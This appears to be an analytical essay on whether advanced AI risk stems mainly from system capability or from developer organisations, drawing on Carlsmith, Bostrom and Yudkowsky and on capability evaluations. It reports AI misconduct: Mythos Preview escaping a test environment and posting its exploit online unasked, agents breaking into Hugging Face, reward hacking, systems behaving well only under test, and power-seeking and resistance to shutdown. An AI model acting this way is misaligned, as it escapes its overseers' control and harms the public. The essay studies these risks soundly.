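# Whether AI risk comes mainly from what the systems can do or from the organisations that build them

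## The developer's competence and the system's capability

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about where the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from. Some think a system is dangerous if it can do things like break into computers or help to design a weapon, whoever made it. Others think the danger comes from the organisations that build and deploy the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from how those organisations behave. A government's view on this affects whether it will want to test the systems or inspect the companies. The disagreement is easy to overlook because people treat the same evidence, such as a security breach or a resignation letter, sometimes as a fact about the developer and sometimes as a fact about its product.

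People commonly infer that a company that blunders in public cannot have built anything very dangerous. Something like this inference appears in TechCentral.ie's opinion column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, which discusses the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The column attributes the attack to "a simulation of thought copying hacker games" and to dreadful IT security. It calls the breach extremely bad and has separate reasons for thinking that language models cannot decide anything, but it also relies partly on the poor security to make the attackers look unimpressive. A successful attack on weak defences is evidence about the defences, and leaves open whether the attackers could have overcome stronger ones.

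Some people infer that a reckless company will be incompetent, and others that a responsible company will build something safe. Anthropic benefits most from the second inference, since many observers regard the company as a leader on safety. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects both inferences. It argues that companies that cut corners often compete very well, and that observers judge the cautious ones by comparison with their less careful competitors. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that technology companies make a third inference, presenting AI as dangerous because it is the product of their special genius.

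All of these arguments draw a conclusion about a system from a premise about the people who build it. They need a further premise to connect the two, for instance that an organisation which is bad at security must also be bad at building capable software. Such a premise may be true in a given case (a company with no competent engineers will not build a very capable system), but it is an empirical claim that has to be argued for.

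### Capability, propensity, power and safeguards

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a working attack). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's own testers worked. They placed a program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet, asked the model, in effect, to find a security flaw, and left it to work alone. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report. One report described a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

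A system's *capability* is what it can do when users prompt it well and give it tools and enough time, whether or not it normally does so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers a philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also separates competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly refers to behaviour under ideal conditions. Conditions such as the number of attempts matter a good deal. Anthropic's testers found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs, and if they had stopped after five, they might well have concluded that the model could not find it.

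How far Mythos Preview surpassed its rivals is disputed. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Resolving the dispute would show how rare the capability was, but the definitions do not depend on it.

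*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. The Firefox and OpenBSD results are poor evidence of it, because the testers had told the model to look for flaws. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* recounts a better example from Anthropic's description of another test. The model broke out of a closed test environment, apparently as a researcher had asked, and emailed the researcher to report success. Then, without being asked, it posted its exploit on several obscure public websites. Unlike the escape, which is evidence of capability, the posting is evidence of propensity, though a single episode cannot establish how strong the tendency is.

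Capabilities and propensities are also modelled differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model in testing theory, in which the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ converts any number into a probability. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which gives, apart from a scaling factor, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the tendency. Success is likely only when that strength lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, a system choosing between gambles can fail because it is reckless or because it is too timid to take a good bet.

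In tests of six families of language models, ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone. The tests used deliberately easy multiple-choice questions on matters such as a preference for red over blue. The result therefore supports measuring the two separately, but it does not show how often a capable system would do serious harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) predicts that tendencies will matter more as systems improve, because fewer dangerous acts will be beyond their ability.

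*Power* means the access, permissions and resources through which a system can change things in the world. Mythos Preview was formidably capable but had almost no power inside its sealed container. When evaluators at the British government's AI Security Institute gave the model network access and explicit directions, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a narrow capability can have large consequences when it operates through a powerful interface. Risk also depends on the setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, among frail people who move unpredictably, and in a factory, where maintenance staff are the most exposed.

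*Safeguards* are measures that stop a capability from causing harm. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists several, including training a model to refuse requests, monitoring its use and widening access in phases. Anthropic initially let only selected industry partners and open-source developers use Mythos Preview, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to develop exploits as a main reason. The restriction did not change what the model could do, which is why the failure of a safeguard can matter so much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, though this figure does not measure injuries.

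The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes much the same distinctions. It has separate lists for a model's capabilities (e.g. offensive cyber skills), its propensities (e.g. a tendency to use capabilities harmfully) and its "affordances", such as access to tools. A different part of the Code covers the developer's "risk culture". One indicator is whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, which no test of the model could reveal.

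### Three kinds of competence

"Competent" is too broad a word for a developer because it covers skill at making capable systems, skill at making systems safe and keeping them safe, and willingness to use that safety skill when it requires sacrifices. A company can have any of these without the others.

Developers have plainly become better at making systems capable than at making them safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes systems that match specialists on demanding examinations, but also reports that users can still sometimes extract harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A developer's willingness to make its systems safe is separate from its skill at doing so. Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, mentions a succession of former employees of the leading companies who say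 those companies do not take safety seriously enough. That could be true of a company with excellent safety researchers. Equally, a scrupulous laboratory might delay a product for months and still not know what to repair.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer lacks the skill to make its systems safe or the willingness to do so. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. If the charge is accurate, the company may have lacked the skill to do what it promised, or it may have had the skill but decided that keeping the promise meant giving up too much. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is also ambiguous. It is good evidence that Anthropic can build a capable system and some evidence that it will forgo sales, but it does little to show that the company can make the system safe, because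 holding back a product takes little of that skill.

A developer's public blunder is usually evidence about its safety skill or its willingness to be careful. It is weak evidence that the developer can't build something dangerous, because that depends on its skill at making capable systems. Similarly, a reputation for responsibility is mostly evidence of willingness, so it is weak evidence that the developer has the skill to make its systems safe.

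### How a developer can make what it does not understand

The way companies make modern AI is another reason the developer is an unreliable guide to the system. Programmers write the instructions for conventional software, but in deep learning, the method behind all the leading systems, developers write a training procedure and the instructions never exist in readable form. The system is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the connections between them have adjustable strengths, called weights. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each bad prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers or completed tasks, and finally connect it to tools.

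The developer chooses the data, the computing power and what counts as success, but not the internal method by which the model succeeds, and it cannot determine that method by inspecting the weights. Abilities also develop together. A model that gets better at reading code, reasoning about it and persisting through long tasks has most of what it needs to find security flaws, whether or not anyone intended this. Carlini and colleagues say this happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not explicitly train for these skills. They report that the improvements that made it better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

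Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that account and suspects that the leap came from serious, targeted training. Beren admits to guessing from outside, while Anthropic knows what it did but has published too little for others to check. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, since "not explicitly" leaves room for a great deal of training on related tasks. The general point has support beyond this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that unexpected capabilities and propensities are often discovered only after deployment. A developer can therefore be competent and still not know what its system can do.

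### Strong and weak systems, careful and careless developers

If the two judgements are separate, they can combine in four ways. In the table below, a strong system is one whose capabilities could contribute to large-scale harm, and a careful developer is one that has safety skill and uses it even when that means giving something up.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak system** | A coding assistant catches routine mistakes. The developer tests it, is frank about its limits and keeps people in charge of important decisions. Errors occur and someone corrects them. | The developer sells an unreliable program for use in hospitals or banks, with little supervision. Harm comes from its errors and can be grave for those affected. |
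| **Strong system** | The system finds flaws that experts have missed. The developer restricts access, monitors use and warns the makers of the affected software. Harm requires a safeguard to fail or an ability to escape notice. | The developer releases the same system to anyone, or isolates it badly. Criminals, or the system itself, can exploit flaws before anyone repairs them. |

Some critics place the whole industry in the upper right-hand cell. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) argues that AI is not intelligent at all and that companies have recklessly put it into critical roles. It cites an AI search answer that vouched for a con artist posing as a professional footballer because he had spread the claim across the internet. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport also dismisses superintelligence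 (AI far more capable than any human) and harshly criticises the companies, which he thinks are too eccentric to act reasonably. Some readers of Anthropic's announcement worried about the lower right-hand cell. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on what would have happened if the model had been released with open weights, meaning that its parameters were published for anyone to run and change.

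The table is a simplification, since carefulness comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares would also deny that any present company belongs in the left-hand column. The table leaves out how much power a system has, although whether a weak system is harmful depends largely on what people have connected it to.

### Four positions on the main source of risk

People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about which factor matters most. Some think the danger grows chiefly with what systems can do. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Others think the main danger is a developer that lacks the skill or the will to keep its systems safe, which is roughly what the former employees in Thornhill's column allege. A third group focuses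 on the power and setting that people give a system. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that access, authority and too little oversight can be enough to make even an unreliable system harmful. A fourth group worries most about corporate decisions and concentrated power. TVW also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to mediate what people read and hear.

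## The case that capability is the main source of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contain the best-known arguments that danger grows chiefly with what systems can do. Both books are about superintelligence, which does not exist yet. The three writers argue, in outline, that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, that a sufficiently capable system could secure them against human opposition, and that nobody can yet reliably determine what goals a system ends up with. If all of that is true, it makes little difference who builds the system.

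Bostrom's most famous example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. As Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes it, the machine first diverts resources from everything else people use them for. People then try to stop it, and since it would make fewer paper clips if they succeeded, it has a reason to protect itself and fight them. The machine need not hate anyone, and its manufacturer may have meant well. Bostrom also argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so people should not count on an intelligent machine to realise that making paper clips doesn't justify fighting them.

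### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as most people pursue money. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, lists staying in existence, preventing changes to one's goals, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants paper clips, for example, has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it judges any change by the goal it has now and expects fewer paper clips if it is altered to want something else.

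A small calculation shows why the hypothesis is plausible. Suppose that ten outcomes are open to a system, that nine of them require it to keep running while the tenth follows if someone switches it off, and that its goal ranks the ten at random. The chance that the top-ranked outcome is one of the nine is 9/10, so most such goals give the system a reason to avoid being switched off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, which Korzekwa (2023) cites as a reason for caution in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, counts power-seeking among the leading reasons for concern about AI but disputes how much such theorems prove. The calculation also assumes random goals, and developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to accept correction, among other things, and if that training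 works, it favours goals that rank shutdown high.

Carlsmith (2021) gives a more guarded version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He applies the hypothesis only to systems that make plans, understand how power works in the world, and would in some circumstances pursue a flawed objective. He thinks we should expect such systems, by default, also to seek power in ways their designers did not intend. He regards this as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. For instance, a flaw in a system that runs an electrical grid might make it cut off one of two towns during certain storms. That would be harmful, but engineers could notice and fix it. It would be far worse if the system also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to take away its control of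 the grid. Carlsmith grants that training might produce systems that never consider such plans even though their objectives are flawed. He suspects this would be hard, because the systems would be well placed to see that power would help them.

Some experimental evidence supports this, though it is slight. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to take the blocks and barricade themselves in. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the walls, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. But this was a simple game in which controlling objects was a legitimate way to win, and nobody was trying to train the habit out of the agents.

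Some critics reply that most people are intelligent and yet show little appetite for power. Carlsmith thinks this is because gaining power usually takes them a lot of effort. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, and law and conscience restrain them. A very capable machine might gain power easily and lack a conscience. Other critics attribute human ambition to natural selection, which AI systems have not undergone. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to one form of this objection. Evolution did not select against ambition in humans, and developers who actively try to train it out of their systems may find it fairly easy.

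Instrumental convergence matters to this dispute because it links what a system can do to what it tends to do. If the hypothesis is right, a system that plans well and has a flawed goal will tend to seek power even though nobody trained it to. The tendency depends on the flawed goal as well as on capability.

### From a capable system to "anyone builds it"

Carlsmith treats power-seeking as the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to permanent catastrophe, because with other malfunctions it is harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem in time. He observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to frustrate the people cleaning it. A capable system that was seeking power would do both, perhaps more cleverly than the people opposing it.

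A system may not need extraordinary ability to get out of its developer's control. Korzekwa gives the example of the Morris worm, a self-copying program released in 1988, which could not make high-level decisions but hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. He concludes that the danger to the public begins while a system is still in development, and that inspecting the finished product, as one would inspect a car, comes too late. The worm is better evidence that a system can escape than that it can cause a catastrophe, because it had no plan for what to do after spreading and humanity recovered without much trouble.

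Writers often compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith likens AI to "a second advanced species" in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the full report, however, he calls the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide a good deal about how they build and train AI.

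All these authors say that developers cannot yet reliably choose a system's goals. Developers reward behaviour, and a system can earn the reward in ways they did not foresee. Korzekwa mentions a simulated robot that human judges trained to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Brookings describes an agent trained to score points in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. These cases are old, and modern language models understand ordinary instructions far better, but the underlying problem remains. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every training example, the rewards cannot favour the one the developer intended, and the difference may appear only when the system meets a new situation.

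Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, whoever built it. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* cites Volkswagen and Boeing as companies that cut corners and remained competitive. It also argues that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. A separate claim in it is that even if today's technology did make this possible, an AI company would almost certainly fumble, given "the level of competence and seriousness we see today".

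The claim about fumbling concerns organisations. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a headline from July 2025, according to which Elon Musk's company xAI had won a contract from the US Department of Defense while the most advanced version of its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. They also complain that even the more cautious companies have vague and poorly considered plans. This evidence does not show what a superintelligence could do, or whether anyone could control one. A company could in principle disprove the claim by becoming more competent and more serious, but only a scientific advance could disprove the claim about methods.

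The extra claim, that today's companies would fail to solve the problem, makes their case harder to reject, since a reader who doubts that the problem is impossible may still doubt that these companies will solve it. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the book's title. The word "anyone" in the title depends on the claim about methods, because if the trouble is with today's companies, a better organisation might succeed, and it would matter a great deal who built the system.

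### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report separates the assumptions into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems. Such a system has *advanced* capabilities, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also *plans* in pursuit of objectives and is *strategically* aware, so it could predict what would happen if someone tried to turn it off about as well as a person could.

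The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares the two groups of estimates. The rough classification in its last column is not Carlsmith's.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Main subject |
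|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% | Capability |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Developers' choices |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% | Available safety skill |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Deployers' choices |
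| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5% | Capability, and society's ability to respond |
| Catastrophe: the loss of control destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | A judgement of value |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Halving the probability of the premise about timelines, which is about capability, would reduce the total to about 2.6 per cent. Halving the probability of the premise about high-impact failures instead, which is largely about what deployers do, would have the same effect. This follows from multiplication rather than from anything specific to AI, and it doesn't show which probability would be easier to halve. But it does mean that Carlsmith's 5 per cent isn't a measure of the danger from capability alone.

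His figures also imply that the balance shifts as capability arrives. If we became certain that people could build APS systems and had strong incentives to do so, the total would rise to about 10 per cent. The remaining uncertainty would be about whether anyone could make the systems safe, what deployers did with them, whether society could recover, and how bad the result would be. But capability affects more than one row of the table. A stronger system is also harder to stop once it has begun to misbehave, so greater capability would raise the probability of disempowerment as well as bringing the date forward.

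Carlsmith's report devotes a section to why anyone would deploy a power-seeking AI system, and his answer is mostly about people. Decision-makers may wrongly believe the system is safe, or they may knowingly accept the risk for profit, prestige or a lead over a competitor. Each of them would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, as a polluter does. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Carlsmith does not think this outcome is inevitable. Drug companies compete fiercely without a general collapse in safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability, and an AI system that visibly misbehaved would not be much use to anyone.

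The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises about timelines, incentives and the difficulty of alignment. Multiplied together, those three come to about 42 per cent on their figures and 21 per cent on his. The last three premises come to 25 per cent on Carlsmith's figures but only 0.5 per cent on theirs. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that dangerous systems would exist and be hard to make safe, but they also thought it much more likely that people would prevent the worst outcomes. Part of the difference is philosophical, since they were far less sure that a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe.

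The forecasters put the overall probability at 1 per cent, although multiplying their median answers gives 0.2 per cent. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters' records on questions about the distant future. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to Carlsmith, who has no record on such questions either.

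The exact totals deserve little weight. Carlsmith says his central estimate in 2021 varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and that optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future, this time with no 2070 cutoff. Rohin Shah, who entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's, got 3 per cent, according to the Alignment Newsletter. These calculations leave out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, so Carlsmith regards his total as a lower bound.

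Soares is at the other extreme, putting the risk above 77 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praises the report and agrees with its conclusion but objects to its method. He argues that a long chain of premises tends to produce a small number, because people hesitate to assign any single link a probability near 1. One could equally list all the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5 per cent, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. Soares's pessimism also depends partly on institutions, because he expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that we would probably fail even if alignment were not especially hard.

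### The gap between capability and competence

Capability makes a system dangerous "whoever builds it" only if no developer can control what the system tends to do. A superintelligence that its makers could reliably direct would still be dangerous in the wrong hands and would give its owners alarming power, but the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply to it, because that argument assumes the system has a flawed goal. The danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe therefore arises when systems become too capable for even the best available developer to keep safe.

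Suppose capability could be measured on a scale, and that a careless developer can keep systems safe up to 40 and the best developer up to 60. At 30, everyone's systems are safe. At 50, only the best developer's system is safe, so it matters who builds it. At 80, neither developer can keep a system safe, so it no longer matters who builds it. If researchers then learned to keep systems safe up to 90, the builder would matter again at 80, even though the system would be just as capable. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about superintelligence and still tell us little about weaker systems, where the difference between developers could be large.

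People inside the industry describe a gap of this kind. Carlsmith writes that neither Anthropic nor any other actor has an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. He spent much of the previous year working on the most promising plan he could think of, which he summarises as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Insiders are well placed to know what the industry can do, so these admissions are good evidence that nobody has yet closed the gap. They are much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that nobody could close it with anything like present methods.

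Carlsmith disagrees here with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He distinguishes a system that would not seek power improperly in any physically possible situation from one that will not do so in the situations it encounters. He expects the first standard to be very difficult to meet. He is much less sure that the second is, because developers can meet it partly by limiting a system's abilities, monitoring it, and controlling where people use it. In 2021 he thought the premise about alignment difficulty was more likely than not to be false. Yudkowsky would answer that if a system would kill you in some possible circumstances, something is badly wrong with your project, and Carlsmith agrees that this is at least a warning sign. But anyone who thinks the second standard is attainable must also think that the developer's care makes a difference, because someone has to maintain the limits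 and monitoring.

Decisions about when to stop have the same structure. A comment under Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky was asked what level of capability should lead the company to halt. Speaking for himself, he said no capability threshold would settle the question. Given strong enough evidence that a system was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable it was. If it could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. In uncertain cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act or merely make the company look foolish. In this answer, capability determines how bad a mistake would be, but Karnofsky needs other evidence to tell whether he is making one.

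*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a March 2026 essay by Carlsmith, distinguishes two ways to narrow the gap between what AI systems can do and what their developers can handle. Safety progress raises the level of capability that developers can handle, while capability restraint holds back the systems themselves. Carlsmith adds risk evaluation, because a developer that can't tell how dangerous its system is doesn't know whether it has a gap to close. Someone who believes that capability is the main source of risk will tend to favour restraint. But the case for restraint is strongest when safety research is going badly, so it also depends on a judgement about developers' competence.

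### Distance, exaggeration and good behaviour

Some critics accept most of the argument but deny that it is urgent. In July 2025, Brookings agreed that developing a superintelligence before solving the alignment problem would be extremely risky, but considered the prospect remote. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician, and doubted that existing methods would lead to general intelligence. Nine months later, Mythos Preview was finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Mythos Preview is not a superintelligence, and one can reasonably think it is far from being one. But the critics' objection depends on dangerous capabilities being far away, so it becomes weaker each time one arrives earlier than expected.

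Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks this reaction is very common, and therefore advises company employees who speak in public to avoid financial conflicts of interest. The suspicion is fair when a company describes its own latest model, since it usually controls the evidence and has something to sell. It is less plausible as an explanation of the argument's origin, because Omohundro was writing about these instrumental goals in 2008, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

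The companies also have reasons to make the danger sound smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent, yet he told Congress that AI models should be treated much like cars or aeroplanes, as useful machines that can kill if badly designed or misused. A company trying to frighten its audience could have chosen a stronger comparison. Amodei has since called for a slower pace of development. Carlsmith acknowledges that because he will hold shares in Anthropic, a decision in favour of safety could cost him money. An outsider cannot tell from the incentives alone whether a given warning is too strong or too weak, and has to examine the reasoning behind it.

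The most natural objection is that millions of people already use capable systems every day, and these systems have mostly behaved well and have not tried to seize power. Carlsmith replies first that selection could explain this. Developers have strong reasons to withhold a system that visibly disobeys them, so the systems they release will be those that behaved well in tests, including any that would behave badly in conditions the tests did not cover. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well on purpose, because it expected more freedom once it was deployed. To do that, it would have to know what it was and whether it was in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats this situational awareness as a separate precondition of the argument. Korzekwa mentions a primitive version in which simulated organisms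 evolved to recognise a test environment and stop reproducing there, which kept the researcher from removing them. The organisms did not understand what they were doing, which suggests that selection can produce the pattern without deliberate deceit.

This reply leaves the theory open to refutation, even though a deceptive system may also behave well, because the value of good behaviour as evidence depends on how capable the system is. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be sound or deceptive, and that a sound system always passes our test. If a deceptive system is so clumsy that it passes only one time in ten, a pass raises the probability that the system is sound from 50 to about 91 per cent. If a deceptive system is skilled enough to pass nine times in ten, a pass raises that probability only to about 53 per cent. Good behaviour by today's systems is therefore evidence that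 they are sound, at least where their deceptions would usually be clumsy, and Carlsmith himself expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance. Good behaviour gives much less reassurance about systems that are better at recognising a test.

There have already been incidents during tests that developers had designed and were supposed to be containing. Mythos Preview posted its exploit on public websites without being asked to, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither episode comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity. They can be read as early signs of the propensities that Bostrom predicted or as failures of supervision, and we cannot determine which reading is correct from the theory of instrumental convergence alone.

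## How dangerous capabilities are measured, and what the measurement owes to the developer

Anyone who thinks that danger grows with capability needs a way to find out what a system can do. The usual method is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a system can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm. The developer influences the result because it chooses which version outsiders may test and for how long, and it usually runs most of the tests itself. A low score may mean that the system is weak or that nobody tried hard enough to make it succeed, so a regulator cannot ignore the developer when interpreting the result.

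### How capability became the thing to test

Two papers from 2023 did much to make capability the focus of assessment. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, urged developers to test whether a model had dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully, and to base decisions about training and release on the results. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed regulating highly capable models that might pose severe risks to public safety. It called for developers to assess those risks before release and let outsiders scrutinise the models.

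Measuring capabilities suits governments because officials can apply the same test to every company's model without having to decide which chief executive to trust. So far, though, laws have mostly used the computing power used in training as a rough stand-in for capability.

Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability, called *capability thresholds*, and the safeguards that each would require (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Other companies wrote similar documents. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared three of them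 and found that all three included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for testing, and conditions under which the company would halt development.

Under a policy like this, the safeguards depend on the test results. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will protect the model less well than its own rules require, without knowing that it has broken them.

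### An assessment from start to finish

A recent example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model the company released on 22 September 2026. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Among other things, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

The assessment starts from a threat scenario, and Anthropic has two. In the first, CB-1, the model meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, the model substitutes for rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Each scenario therefore rests on an assumption about what stops attackers now. If that assumption is wrong, even excellent tests may measure the wrong thing.

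Evaluators won't make a weapon to test the scenarios, so they need stand-in tasks that call for similar skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a slightly earlier model, lists both automated evaluations and evaluations run by people. The automated tasks for CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting which variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells, will still package properly. Good results show that a model can do part of a specialist's work, but not that it could guide a project from beginning to end or help someone whose cultures keep dying for no obvious reason. Watching novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI is a more direct test, but it is slow and expensive.

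The evaluators then have to get the model's best performance, which is called *elicitation*. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, so Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Prompts, tools, and the number of attempts also affect the result, as they did in the thousand-run search that found the OpenBSD flaw.

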